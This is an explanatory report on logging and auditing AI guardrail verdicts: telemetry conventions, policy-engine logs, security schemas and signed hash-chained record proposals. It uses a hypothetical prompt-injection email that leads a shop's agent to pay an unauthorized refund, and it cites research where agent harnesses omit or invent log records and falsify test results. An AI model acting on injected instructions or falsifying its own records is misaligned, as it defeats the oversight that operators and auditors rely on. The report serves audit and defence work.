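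The pull request closed for procedural reasons on the day it opened, so OpenTelemetry had neither accepted nor rejected the idea of recording verdicts. A member of the project, trask, said that OpenTelemetry doesn't usually handle semantic conventions through enhancement proposals and pointed to the new repository for AI conventions and its weekly meetings. eeee2345 agreed to continue in issue 132 in that repository and promised a draft pull request once the fields were settled.

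### After the move to a separate repository

The new repository dates from May 5, 2026, and had 123 open issues by May 22, according to Ecosyste.ms, which indexes open-source projects. In June, version 1.42.0 of OpenTelemetry's main conventions moved the AI definitions there, Wang reports. The aim was to let the AI conventions change faster and have their own version numbers.

The repository contradicts a June 22 report in Business Tech Navigator, a trade publication, that the responsible group had released a stable specification. In June, the repository's front page had the line "No releases published", and the entry for OpenTelemetry's schema URL, which would identify the version of the conventions a trace follows, was "TODO". Wang found no official release as of August 21. On December 4, Holloran wrote that everything in the repository was still marked "Development" and that field names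 could change.

At least one field name appears to have changed already. The field for tokens that a provider writes to its cache is `cache_creation` in OpenTelemetry's list of the moved fields and `cache_write` in Holloran's article. This change is a nuisance for someone tracking costs, but renaming a verdict field would be more serious for an auditor, because a search under the new name would return no denials from before the change.

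Different versions can also be in use at once. To avoid breaking existing dashboards, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* says that instrumentation written for version 1.36 or earlier should not switch to newer names by default. Users have to opt in through a setting. Two products can therefore both follow OpenTelemetry's advice and use different names for the same thing. An auditor would need to know which version each product used, and the missing schema URL makes that harder.

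OpenTelemetry's list of the fields that moved has nine standard operations, none of which is a safety check, and no verdict field. Wang's August summary of the new repository includes other operations, such as planning and memory, but no safety check. It mentions only the evaluation event as a place for a test result. OpenTelemetry may have added a draft since August, but by Holloran's account it would still be in development.

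### Products that have gone ahead

Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, a product may use its own operation name if none of the standard ones fits. A vendor can therefore emit a span for a safety check today, without waiting for a standard one, and still comply.

Microsoft has published code for this that closely resembles the `apply_guardrail` draft. A developer opens a guardrail span, runs the check, and records any findings and the decision, with an optional reason for the decision. The span should be a child of the operation that the check protects. In the shop's trace, this would put the gate's span inside the refund tool's span, so the investigator could match the verdict to the right refund without comparing timestamps. Microsoft has Python and JavaScript versions, and the JavaScript documentation lists the policy among the details of a check.

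In Microsoft's sample code, the span starts with the decision ALLOW, and the program changes it to DENY after the check finds hate speech. If the check crashed before the change, the span would presumably keep its initial ALLOW. Starting the span without a decision would be safer. The code's methods also don't record whether the application enforced the DENY, so they alone would not distinguish an enforced DENY from one issued in monitor-only mode.

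Each finding is an event named `microsoft.security.finding`. The vendor prefix is appropriate because no common name exists, but a tool that counts findings from several vendors has to be set up to recognize this name. Microsoft also writes findings as events on the span, a method OpenTelemetry began advising against in March 2026. A future common standard would probably use log entries, so Microsoft might have to change both the event name and where it stores findings.

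NVIDIA follows OpenTelemetry's conventions for calls to models but uses its own field for the verdict. When a check in NeMo Guardrails blocks a request, the software sets `rail.stop` to true on the check's span, according to NVIDIA's documentation. The field clearly identifies blocks but is less informative about other outcomes, because a check that passed the email and one that edited it could both lack the field.

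OpenInference has had its GUARDRAIL span for longer, and Arize donated OpenInference to OpenTelemetry in June 2026. The donation could help establish a standard label for safety checks, but it would not settle how to write the verdict, which in OpenInference's example is part of a free-text output.

Developers have good reasons not to wait for the committee. They need to debug their checks now, and working code can reveal problems that a discussion of field names would miss. But once a product uses its own names, its maker has a reason to oppose a standard with different ones. With only a few products, a table translating their names is still manageable, and a common standard could include one.

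### Can a trace serve as an audit record?

If OpenTelemetry agreed on fields for the verdict, the enforcement action and the policy version, the shop's traces would be much easier to read. But they would still be diagnostic data, which operators routinely discard or alter for good reasons.

Many operators keep only a sample of their traces to save money. A sampler that decides when a span starts can use only the fields available at that moment. Holloran explains that this is why the AI conventions ask for the operation, the provider and the server address at the start. No check has returned a verdict by then, so the sampler can't use one to decide which traces to keep. If the shop keeps one trace in ten at random, there is a 90% chance that it will discard the trace of the $4,800 refund. If the same attack succeeded through five separate emails, there would be a 59% chance of losing all five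 traces.

The shop could instead wait until each trace is complete and keep every one that contains a denial, a method called tail sampling. A common verdict field would help most here, because the shop could find denials from every vendor with one rule instead of writing a separate condition for each product. A rule that keeps only traces with errors would discard the refund's trace, because correctly returning "deny" is not an error.

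Data can also disappear by accident. *OpenTelemetry Collector* describes a Collector that runs short of memory during an incident and silently drops spans, so the dashboard looks normal while the incident continues. OpenTelemetry's *When Missing Telemetry Is the Signal* (2026) likewise notes that an empty dashboard can mean either that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting, and that events can go missing between services that all appear healthy. These losses tend to happen under heavy load, so an attacker who sends thousands of emails could overload the Collector and make it drop the spans the shop most needs.

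A trace can also be incomplete because of how a product creates its spans. NVIDIA explains that NeMo Guardrails' default engine rebuilds them from a log after the request has finished. A crash halfway through a request would therefore probably leave no spans for it. An experimental engine writes them while the request runs. A trace is also limited to what the instrumentation can record. Wang, writing for TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway for AI traffic, notes that a gateway can't record tools that an agent runs locally or calls that bypass it. If the refund tool connected directly to the payment company, the trace could include everything that passed through the gateway and still omit the refund.

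The shop's traces may also hold only part of an email, even if it turns on content capture, which is off by default. Prompts can exceed the size limits of many storage systems, as Holloran notes, and OpenTelemetry lets instrumentation filter or shorten messages. If the hidden instructions were at the end of a long email, the software could cut them off. An auditor who ran the stored text through Vendor A's filter might then get a score much lower than 0.62 and wrongly conclude that the filter had malfunctioned.

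Finally, operators can change spans before storing them. OpenTelemetry (2026) announced version 1 of its Transformation Language in October and declared it stable for traces, metrics and logs. A shop might sensibly use it to delete card numbers from every span that passes through the Collector. An administrator with the same access could replace "deny" with "allow", or delete the field. OpenTelemetry's list of AI fields includes no signature or hash that would reveal the change, so an auditor would have to rely on the shop's access controls and on copies held elsewhere.

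The shop claims that its gate stopped every refund above $500. One surviving trace could still contradict that claim, but an incomplete sample of traces could not support it, for the reason Zhao and colleagues give.

An operator could make traces more reliable by turning off sampling for safety checks, saving spans to disk before sending them and restricting who can edit them, but it would then have built something close to a separate audit system. The threat-detection proposal discusses a separate event format, CloudEvents, but recommends fields on existing spans, partly because that "avoids a second pipeline". That is a reasonable choice for monitoring, but a second pipeline may be worth building for audits, since the operator could then keep every verdict while sampling its traces as heavily as it liked. Each verdict could include the trace's identifier, so an investigator could look up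 the surrounding steps if the trace still existed.

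## Decision logs from policy engines and security tools

Companies use policy engines to decide who may open which file, scanners to find flaws in code, and security products to stop attacks. Each of these fields already has a shared format for recording results. Vendor B's refund gate closely resembles this kind of software, but Vendor A's classifier resembles it less.

### A policy engine's record

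Open Policy Agent (OPA) is an open-source policy engine. A program sends it a question, such as whether an agent may issue a refund, and OPA applies written rules and returns a decision. If Vendor B had built its gate on OPA, the $4,800 refund might leave this record, with field names from Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs*:

```
"decision_id":  "7f3a-91c2",
"trace_id":     "4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736",
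"timestamp":    "2026-03-12T09:14:02Z",
"bundles":      { "refunds": { "revision": "41" } },
"path":         "shop/refunds/allow",
"input":        { "tool": "issue_refund", "amount": 4800,
                  "card": "**REDACTED**" },
"result":       false,
"requested_by": "10.0.0.7:41822",
"masked":       [ "/input/card" ]
```

OPA also returns the `decision_id` to the calling program, so the shop could store it with the refund. The `trace_id` links the decision to the rest of the trace. The `revision` identifies which version of the bundle, a package of policy files, OPA used. The `path` names the rule, and the `input` holds the facts the program submitted. `requested_by` is usually a network address, which identifies the calling software but not the person it was acting for.

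The `result` can take any form. In OPA's own documentation, one sample record has the text "true" and another has the logical value true, so a program that counts approvals should look for both.

An OPA masking rule can erase or overwrite a value, and the record then lists the affected field under `erased` or `masked`. An auditor can therefore see, for example, that the input originally included a card number. A rule can also erase the decision itself, but the record then lists `/result` under `erased`. OpenTelemetry's Collector can edit records without listing what it changed.

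The log may still be incomplete. Operators can write drop rules, and one of OPA's examples discards every approval from a particular rule. They can also limit how many decisions per second OPA holds for upload. OPA discards any decisions over the limit, so a flood of requests could hide a denial here too. An investigator might find the gap by comparing the decision log with the separate request log, because OPA numbers incoming requests, but these request numbers appear only at some logging settings.

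### Running a past decision again

With this record and an archived copy of revision 41, the investigator can load the old policy, submit the same input and check that OPA returns `false` again. Submitting the input to revision 42 would show whether the later policy would have permitted the refund. This works because a rule such as "no refund above $500" always gives the same answer to the same input.

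However, the revision is only a label. In OPA's sample record, it decodes to "sys/catalog" and the number 4071, which looks like a pointer to a stored version rather than a fingerprint of its contents. If the shop has deleted the old bundle, the label is useless. The investigator also can't rerun the rule if a masking rule erased the amount.

Some rules depend on outside information. A refund rule might look up the customer's past refunds over the network, and the answer could be different the next day. OPA can record the inputs and results of these lookups in a field called `nd_builtin_cache`, which is meant for debugging and "decision replay". If the field makes a record too big to upload, OPA drops the field and keeps the rest. Network lookups are the most likely to make the record too big, so OPA may discard the data in the same cases where it is needed for a replay.

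The same method partly works for classifiers. Suppose the shop's rule sends each email to Vendor A's classifier and allows the email if the score is below 0.70. The cache would contain the email and its score, say 0.62. A year later, after Vendor A has withdrawn the classifier, the investigator can still run the rule on the stored score and confirm that "allow" was correct under the rule.

But the investigator can't check whether 0.62 was the right score for the email. An exact version number doesn't help if nobody outside Vendor A ever had a copy of the model. A newer classifier might score the email at 0.85, but that would show only that the two classifiers differ, not that the old one malfunctioned. To allow a full replay, Vendor A would have to keep its retired models and let auditors use them. Vendors do plan to retire models. Model Armor, for example, gives expected retirement dates.

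Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, calls OPA's log the closest existing format to a proposed schema for AI decisions, but points out that no log can reconstruct a neural network's internal reasoning. Even if the model were preserved, rerunning it would only reproduce the score.

### More than pass or fail

SARIF, the Static Analysis Results Interchange Format, is for tools that look for defects in code without running it. OASIS, the standards consortium that publishes it, defines six kinds of result:

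- `pass`: the tool evaluated the rule and found no problem.
- `fail`: the tool found a problem, whose severity goes in a separate field.
- `open`: the tool evaluated the rule but had too little information to decide.
- `review`: a person has to decide.
- `notApplicable`: the tool did not evaluate the rule, because it doesn't apply to this target.
- `informational`: the tool has something to report that isn't a problem, such as the version of a compiler.

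The difference between `open` and `review` confused at least one member of the committee that wrote the standard. The replies in OASIS's *Change draft for #317* (2019) distinguish the two by what the user should do next. A tool that tries to prove code correct returns `open` when it can't prove the code right or wrong, and the programmer should then give it more information. A tool returns `review` when it can't check a rule at all, such as a rule against web pages relying on color alone to highlight important information, and a person has to check the page instead.

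AI checks need the same distinctions as SARIF's six result kinds. A filter that receives an email but not its attachment could return `open`, and a gate that refers refunds to a manager could return `review`. OpenAI's harassment score for an unchecked image would become `notApplicable`. SARIF treats a missing kind as `fail`, which is a safer default than the ALLOW in Microsoft's sample code. But none of the six kinds fits a check that crashed or one that edited the text.

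SARIF also records decisions to ignore a result. A team can attach a "suppression" to a finding, with a status of accepted, under review or rejected, and a written justification. OASIS says this helps teams show an auditor that they looked at every required result and either fixed it or chose not to. An empty list of suppressions means the team has not suppressed the finding, while a missing list means no information is available. Few of the AI formats distinguish these two cases so clearly.

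### What a tool found and what it did

The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) gives security products common fields for the events they report. Query's *Detection Finding* describes the type of event that records what a tool has detected. The security control profile, a separate set of fields, records what the tool did about it. OCSF can attach this profile to a finding or to an ordinary activity, such as a call to another program.

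Tenzir's *security control*, which reproduces the profile from version 1.7.0, lists four main values for the action: allowed, denied, observed and modified. A second field, the disposition, gives the outcome in more detail, with values such as "Blocked", "Quarantined" and "Error". "Alert" means the tool recognized a threat and sent a notification but did not block the request. "Detected" means it found suspicious activity or a policy violation "without further action".

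Some of these values overlap. OCSF lists "Count" as a suitable disposition for both allowed and observed activities, so two vendors could describe the same event differently and both comply. When Vendor C deletes the card number, the action is clearly "modified", but the closest dispositions are for correcting a corrupt file and for deleting content.

Scores are harder to record. OCSF defines confidence as the accuracy of the rule behind a finding, whereas Vendor A's score of 0.62 is a judgment about one email. The profile's risk score field might suit that score better, but it takes only whole numbers, and the profile has no field for the threshold.

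OCSF version 1.8.0, released on March 16, 2026, added an AI operation profile with details of the model, token usage and the roles in a conversation, according to AWS's *OCSF Achieves ITU Support*. Version 1.9.0 was out by late August, when a proposal listed in ITU's *X.icd-schemas* (2026) sought to align a draft international standard with it. In documentation that the GitHub project lmodel generated from a development version of 1.9.0, the AI profile has two fields, one for the model and one for the message context, and no field for a verdict.

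A developer can get around this by attaching both profiles to one event. The AI profile would describe the model behind the refund call, and the security control profile would record what the gate did. OWASP, a software security nonprofit, has a similar idea in its Agent Observability Standard. The example in OWASP's *Extend OCSF* records an agent's tool call as an ordinary API event and labels the agent as a user of type 99, OCSF's number for "other".

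### The component that decides and the component that enforces

Policy engines often run separately from the software that acts on their decisions. That software, called the enforcement point, sends a query to the engine, called the decision point, to check whether a request may proceed, then allows or blocks the request. According to Curity's *OpenID Authorization Exchange (AuthZEN)*, each engine used to have its own language for this exchange, so an enforcement point built for OPA would not work with an engine that used the older XACML standard.

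AuthZEN's *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) gives them a common format for requests and replies. A request has a subject, an action, a resource and optional context. For the shop, these could be the agent, `issue_refund`, the customer's order and the time of day, with the amount as a property of the action. The reply has one required field, `decision`, which is true or false. It can also include context, such as reasons or a request for stronger proof of identity, but the specification does not define the names or meanings of the context's fields.

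A "false" without context can mean either a denial or an error. When an enforcement point sends several requests at once, the engine also returns false for any that cause an error, and only the optional context might show that the request wasn't denied. The enforcement point can also tell the engine to stop at the first denial. In the specification's example, the enforcement point requests decisions on three documents and receives two, because the engine never evaluates the third.

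AuthZEN standardizes the request and reply between an enforcement point and a policy engine, but largely leaves out how to record them. The specification doesn't cover the policy language or how the engine manages its state, so a reply need not identify the policy version. The enforcement point also doesn't report back on what it did. The Dutch government's version of the standard, Logius' *NLgov Profile for OpenID AuthZEN Authorization API 1.0.0*, adds identifiers for the algorithm and the data-processing activity, as well as a link to the trace.

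### The monitor-only refund in each format

Vendor B's gate concluded "deny" and let the refund through. The formats preserve different parts of that event:

| Format | The verdict, "deny" | The gate did not stop the refund | The rule in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPA decision log | `result: false` | no field | bundle revision |
| SARIF | `kind: fail` | a suppression could record the waiver | rule ID |
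| OCSF | optional `authorizations` entry | action "observed", disposition "Detected" | `policy` |
| AuthZEN reply | optional context, if anywhere | `decision: true` | optional context, if anywhere |

OPA's record looks exactly like the record of a refund the gate blocked, because OPA logs the decision it returned and not what the gate did with it. Vendor B could write the monitor-only setting into the policy, so the result includes both "deny" and "not enforced". The log would then record the whole event, but in field names that only Vendor B uses.

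In SARIF, the shop could attach an accepted suppression with the justification "limit under test". This would record why someone tolerated the breach, although SARIF has no dedicated field for that person's name. It would also slightly misuse the format, because suppressing a finding removes it from lists and bug counts. That is harmless for a known flaw in old code but unwise for a gate still being tested, because the shop wants to count every refund the gate would have stopped.

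AuthZEN forbids what the shop did, because the enforcement point must not let a request go forward after a decision of "false". Ignoring the "false" keeps the record of the verdict accurate but breaks the standard. To comply, a monitor-only gate has to return "true" and record its objection in the context, where other products may not be able to interpret it.

OCSF comes closest to preserving the whole event. "Observed" and "Detected" together mean that the gate found a violation and did nothing about it, and the optional list of authorizations can record the "deny". If Vendor B omits that list, the investigator can't tell a blocking rule in monitor-only mode from a rule meant only to raise alerts.

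### Why these formats spread

The sponsors mostly justify these formats by saying that customers had many tools and were tired of translating between them. When OASIS (2020) announced that SARIF had become a standard, with support from Microsoft, FireEye and others, it said the format would let developers combine results from several scanners. AWS makes a similar case for OCSF, saying that security engineers had to write a separate parser for each product and that connecting a new log source could take weeks but now takes hours. AWS led the founding of OCSF, sells services that use it and gives no measurements, so it may overstate the time saved. The project's more than 1,280 contributors from 200 organizations are better evidence of interest.

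OPA's log format was easier to adopt because it comes with the engine, so a company that chooses OPA for its rules gets the format without having to agree on it with anyone. Solozobov describes it as the only open format that was designed for policy decisions and that companies already use at production scale.

It is too early to say whether AuthZEN has succeeded. Its editors came from three companies, and members of the OpenID Foundation approved it by 81 votes to 1, with 25 abstentions (Jordan, 2026, *Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved*). The vote does not show how many products use it.

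AI products now create demand for a shared log schema too. VentureBeat's *OCSF explained* argues that such a schema becomes more valuable when one AI system's records come from gateways, tools and policy engines made by different companies. OCSF's maintainers have also started working with OpenTelemetry's maintainers. But a shared schema can save a security team a lot of translation work even when the logs are missing some events, so this demand gives vendors little reason to record every decision.

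Governments may also add pressure to use OCSF. AWS expects them to adopt it through the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's communications agency. In March 2026 AWS predicted that it would be ratified by June, but the text was still a draft in late August. Britain, Amazon and Cisco were then proposing its tenth revision, and Russia had submitted a paper on "critical issues" in it (listed in ITU, 2026).

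## Proposals for signed records of each decision

The owner of a log can edit it even if it follows a shared format. In 2026 several people, most of them independent researchers, published record formats that make such edits detectable.

*AIREP* (Abak, 2026) splits each decision into up to four linked records. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) defines a log of what an agent does during a session. Solozobov's Decision Event Schema has one record per decision. All three use hash chains and allow or require digital signatures. These techniques protect an existing record, but they can't establish that it was true.

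### Changing one record and deleting another

A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing one letter gives a completely different fingerprint, and cryptographers design these functions so that nobody can find another text with the same one. The shop's three verdicts might form this hash chain, with each record containing the fingerprint of the one before (the fingerprints are invented, and real ones are much longer):

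```
NO.  CONTENT                              PREVIOUS   FINGERPRINT
1    input filter: allow, score 0.62      none       a41f
2    tool gate: deny, not enforced        a41f       7c09
3    output filter: card number removed   7c09       e2b8
```

Suppose an employee changes "deny" to "allow" in record 2. An auditor who recomputes that record's fingerprint now gets, say, 15d3. Record 3 still contains the original fingerprint, 7c09, so the link between records 2 and 3 fails the test.

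The employee could repair the link by writing 15d3 into record 3. No later record contains the fingerprint of record 3, so the chain would pass again. A digital signature on each record would expose this repair. The signer computes the signature from the record and a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If the employee doesn't have the private key, the signatures on records 2 and 3 would both fail after the repair. But if the shop holds the private key, it can sign the altered records again, and the auditor will find nothing wrong.

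Now suppose the employee deletes record 3 instead:

```
NO.  CONTENT                              PREVIOUS   FINGERPRINT
1    input filter: allow, score 0.62      none       a41f
2    tool gate: deny, not enforced        a41f       7c09
```

If record 3 is deleted, every test still passes, because record 2 contains the correct fingerprint for record 1, both signatures are valid, and neither record refers to a third. Deleting record 2 would be riskier, because record 3 would then contain 7c09 where the auditor expects a41f.

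The auditor needs information from outside the chain to detect the loss of record 3. AIREP provides for a witness, an outside party that signs a statement of the chain's length, the number and fingerprint of its newest record, and the time. A statement that the chain had three records and ended in e2b8 would expose the deletion, as well as records that the shop had altered and signed again. But records added after the latest statement are unprotected until the next one, so a witness that signs once a day could miss the deletion of records added since its last statement.

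The Agent Audit Trail recommends, but does not require, a closing record for each session, which can include the number of records. An employee who deletes the end of a session can delete the closing record too, and the session would then look like one that had crashed.

AIREP grades records by how much of this protection they have:

- **AIREP-Core** means that the record has the right structure and its fingerprints are consistent. Anyone could invent a whole chain that meets this level.
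- **AIREP-Authenticated** adds a signature from a key that the auditor already accepts as the producer's. A key that the producer merely includes in the record doesn't count.
- **AIREP-Witnessed** adds a recent statement from a witness that the auditor accepts as independent. Separate keys are not enough, because one company could hold both.

The Agent Audit Trail's five trust levels describe the agent's identity. An agent has no cryptographic identity at L0, a self-signed identity at L1, and an authority-signed identity at L2. L3 uses mutual authentication, and L4 adds continuous monitoring and checks for revoked credentials. Signatures on records are optional at every level, so an L4 agent's records may still be unsigned, and an auditor should not treat the level as a grade for the record.

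### From the verdict to the payment

AIREP's most useful idea for the shop has little to do with cryptography. It keeps four kinds of event apart:

- A Decision record contains the verdict, its basis in policy and a fingerprint of the input.
- A Control record reports that a component sent or received the resulting instruction, or that delivery failed.
- An Execution record reports that an action ran, failed or was suppressed.
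- An Effect record reports what an observer found afterwards, and whether the observer was also the component that acted.

For the $4,800 refund, Vendor B's gate would write a Decision record with the directive `block`, and the refund tool would write an Execution record with the event `executed`. Together, the records would show that the shop paid the refund despite the `block` directive. But none of the fields Abak describes marks monitor-only mode, so the investigator could not tell whether the gate was deliberately being tested or had failed to stop the payment.

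A Decision record can contain one of six directives: `release`, `block`, `defer`, `redact`, `escalate_to_human` and `kill`. Four of these correspond to allow, block, modify and refer to a person. `kill` presumably stops a process that is already running. The meaning of `defer` is less clear, because Abak also writes of deferring an output to a human, which sounds like `escalate_to_human`. If two vendors used `defer` differently, a combined count of their referrals to people would be wrong.

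AIREP also compares the authorised action with the action that ran. If a manager approves a refund of $48 and the agent then pays $4,800, the Control record contains a fingerprint of the approved refund and the Execution record contains one of the refund the tool paid. The fingerprints differ, so the comparison fails. A match is weaker evidence than a mismatch, because a faulty tool could pay $4,800 and still report the fingerprint of the $48 refund. If the Execution record is missing, AIREP's comparison program reports "missing", which leaves open whether the payment happened.

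The Agent Audit Trail addresses the same problem by giving each record a phase, which shows whether the recording component wrote it before, during or after the action. Decisions with the outcome `denied` or `escalated` must have the phase `pre_execution`, because a denial logged afterwards is poor evidence that the check could have stopped the action. Systems that count as high-risk under EU law need one record before every payment and another after it. The recording component sets the phase itself, so there is no independent evidence for it unless the operator adds an optional timestamp from an outside service.

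Its outcomes are `success`, `failure`, `timeout`, `denied` and `escalated`. `success` means the action may proceed in a record written before the action, and means the action worked in a record written afterwards. No outcome describes Vendor C's removal of the card number. `denied` means a check blocked the action, so it would be false for the monitor-only refund. Vendor B could write the decision type "reject" with the outcome `success`, but many readers would read that as a successful rejection.

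The Decision Event Schema handles human intervention better. If a manager overrules the gate, the record must contain both decisions, the time, the manager's pseudonym or role, and the reason. But the schema has no field for recording that software ignored a verdict, as the shop's software did.

### What every record must contain

The Decision Event Schema has ten required fields and the Agent Audit Trail has twelve:

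| Purpose | Decision Event Schema | Agent Audit Trail |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the record | `decision_id`, `schema_version` | `record_id`, `session_id` |
| Identify the agent | none | `agent_id`, `agent_version`, `trust_level` |
| Describe the decision or action | `decision_type`, `logic_type`, `output`, `override_occurred` | `action_type`, `action_detail`, `outcome` |
| Give the time and order | `event_timestamp`, `sequence_number` | `timestamp`, `record_phase`, `parent_record_id` |
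| Reveal later changes | `hash_chain` | `prev_hash` |
| State the level of detail | `evidence_tier` | none |

Neither list includes the policy version. The Agent Audit Trail has an optional reference to a policy, and AIREP requires a basis for each decision but not the exact version of the rules. An auditor could therefore verify every fingerprint and signature on the shop's records and still not know whether the refund limit was $500 or $5,000 that day.

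Solozobov's schema can hold the policy version, but only in its more detailed records. The schema has three tiers of record. A lightweight record has little more than the required fields and is about 200 to 500 bytes. A sampled record, of about 2 to 5 kilobytes, adds the inputs and a shortened account of the rules or model. A full record, of about 5 to 20 kilobytes, also covers links to other systems and the quality of the data. Solozobov suggests lightweight records for routine decisions, sampled records for decisions that cross a risk threshold, and full records for high-stakes decisions.

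This saves storage but works badly when a check fails to recognise an attack. Vendor A's filter scored the malicious email 0.62, below its threshold, so the shop might well treat that verdict as routine. The lightweight record would contain "allow" without the score, threshold or policy version, so the investigator would have the least detail about the decision that let the attack in. The shop could avoid this by selecting the tier according to what the agent can do, such as issue refunds.

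To protect privacy, the Agent Audit Trail forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log and stores fingerprints of them instead. An investigator who has a saved copy of the email can use its fingerprint to confirm that the agent received it, but an investigator without a copy can't recover the text. Sharif writes that nobody can reverse these fingerprints, but Abak points out that an outsider can guess short or predictable content and test each guess. Someone who knew the customer and the order number could probably find the amount of a refund this way.

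Sharif's draft also allows for a customer's right to have personal data erased. The operator replaces the record with a "tombstone" containing the original fingerprint and a reason for the deletion, and checking programs then accept the broken link. A dishonest shop could use a tombstone to delete the record of the gate's denial. But the tombstone would at least show that a record had existed, and an auditor could ask to see the customer's request.

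The Agent Audit Trail is an internet-draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. It has no standing as an IETF standard, and the "Standards Track" label in its header shows only Sharif's aim. This version expires in February 2027. Its legal claims also need checking, because it gives August 2026 as the start of the EU's logging duty, whereas Zhao and colleagues give December 2027 as the earliest date.

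### Outside tests and estimates on paper

To show that a format works across companies, its developers should have one outsider's program write records and another's read them. AIREP has come close to this. Emek Can Doğru wrote a program that produces records in version 0.1.2, and both of AIREP's own checking programs accepted its output on the first attempt. Joel Hillier of the company Certisyn wrote a checking program for version 0.2, and its results matched the expected ones in 17 of 18 cases. Abak attributes the mismatch to an error in the expected results, which Hillier had received along with the test cases.

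Because these two programs use different versions, nobody has yet shown that one outsider can read another's records. Such tests matter because two careful vendors could have followed the old specification and still rejected each other's signatures. Doğru found that it allowed more than one plausible reading of which bytes to sign, and that records based on the other readings failed. Version 0.2 had already fixed the wording. Abak also tried AIREP on eleven invented scenarios based on the public code of Hermes, an agent from Nous Research. Abak did this independently, and it doesn't show that Nous Research uses the format.

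Solozobov has evaluated the Decision Event Schema only on paper. Solozobov searched four research databases for formats with published field definitions, found more than 25 ways of recording automated decisions, and describes eight of them. Solozobov concludes that only the new schema covers models, rules, links between systems and governance information together. This fairly describes a gap, but it is weak evidence that the schema is better, because Solozobov designed it around those four categories. The schema does not record whether software enforced a verdict, and the survey did not compare formats on that point.

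The speed estimates are also uncertain. Solozobov took published results for other logging systems and divided them by 2 to 5 for lightweight records and by 10 to 50 for full ones. A hash chain that handled about 130 records a second would handle only 3 to 13 full records a second. Solozobov calls these figures extrapolations and notes that the 130 records already had some structure, so the estimate may be too low. The schema also excludes generative AI with open-ended outputs. It could record a filter's verdict on the agent's email to a customer, but Solozobov did not design it to describe how the agent came to write that email.

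### When a record counts as saved

A program usually passes a new record to the operating system, which may keep it in memory before writing it to disk. A crash before that write destroys the record, and Shaw's gate lost seven decisions this way.

*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes a prototype that makes the risk explicit by giving each decision a signed receipt marked `durable=true` or `durable=false`. Before issuing a receipt marked `durable=true`, the program waits for the operating system to report that it has saved the record. The program also stores a fingerprint of the exact policy text, which would settle the question about the refund limit.

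Beshane measured the cost on an Apple M4 Pro computer with four workers:

| When the caller gets an answer | Median delay | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| After the policy check, with no record | 0.0009 ms | 1,717,597 |
| After signing, but before the disk write | 0.14 ms | 27,193 |
| After the full disk write | 16.0 ms | 244 |

Almost all of the delay comes from waiting for the disk. The shop's refund takes 660 milliseconds to pay, so another 16 milliseconds would hardly matter. An input filter that checks thousands of messages a second could not wait for each record in this design. Adding workers would not help, because a single lock keeps the records in order. Throughput stayed near 243 records a second with one, four or eight workers, while the median delay rose from about 4 milliseconds to 32. An operator could reasonably wait for the disk before payments and accept `durable=false`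 for routine messages.

After a restart, the prototype reopened, checked and sorted 100,000 records in 961 milliseconds. It discards an incomplete final record, which a crash during a write would leave, and rejects a log with a damaged complete record or a gap in the numbering. It does not detect when someone replaces the whole log with an older valid copy, which amounts to deleting record 3 in the example above. A caller that kept its signed receipt could expose the replacement by requesting the matching record.

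These results come from one computer and one simple text-matching policy. Beshane also admits that an earlier paper on the system reported speeds that its released code did not reproduce. The new design drops the cryptographic proofs used in the earlier one.

### Valid signatures on false records

If Vendor B's gate recorded "deny, enforced" for a refund that went through, the signature could still be valid, the chain unbroken and the record safely on disk. Abak acknowledges that anyone with a valid key can sign a false report or leave events out.

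Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested the problem on agent harnesses, the software that runs an agent, calls tools on the model's behalf and usually writes the log. They added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding tool, and then made aider write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs, because nobody had changed the records after aider wrote them.

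Logs can also have gaps when nobody is trying to hide anything. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends three in one reply, SWE-agent refuses the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but logs neither the reply nor the refusal. In one set of 28 runs of SWE-agent as released, 19 logs lacked tool calls for this or a similar reason. This is a problem for audits of safety checks because auditors want to count refusals.

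Reading a log carefully does not reliably reveal whether it has been altered. When Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 logs, one AI examiner flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered logs but also 42% of the originals. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals.

Zhao and colleagues prove that cryptography on the log cannot close this gap. In one possible version of March at the shop, the agent issues two approved refunds and logs both. In another, it also issues a third refund without approval and leaves it out of the log. The log, its signatures, its chain and any witness's statement about that chain are identical in both versions. A test that uses only this evidence must give the same answer for both, so it can never safely conclude that the agent had approval for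 every refund. The proof holds even if the shop never invents a record.

The sequence number that the Decision Event Schema requires is not enough by itself to detect unrecorded decisions. A missing number shows that a record was deleted, but a system that numbers its own records can leave out a decision and give the next number to the next one it records, leaving no gap.

### Records from someone else

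Dai and colleagues also tested the remedy that Zhao and colleagues recommend, a second record that the agent does not write. They placed a recorder outside the harness, where it could see all traffic with the model, every process that started and every file that changed. They compared the harness's log with this second record. An item found only in the second record meant that the harness had omitted it, and an item found only in the log meant that the harness had invented or changed it.

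With all the rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. In an earlier test, it found 109 of 115 alterations, but with the exceptions chosen beforehand it also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs. Most of these flags had one harmless cause, and only one false alarm remained after the researchers added more exceptions.

They also tried a harness that falsified test results for the model as well as the log, by changing a failed software test into a pass before either received it. The recorded model traffic then contained the same false result. But the recorder had separately stored the exit code of the test process, which exposed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. An organization that recorded only the traffic between its agent and model would miss this kind of falsification.

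Sequence numbers become useful once an outside recorder assigns them. In *HANSARD*, Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) propose recorders at five points: calls to models, calls to tools, messages between agents, writes to memory and delegation to other agents. If a recorder gave the refund call number 41, deleting that entry later would leave a gap between 40 and 42, but a refund that went through an unmonitored connection would never get a number, so there would be no gap. Sardianos and colleagues concede that if the recorder colludes, only records from another organisation can reveal it.

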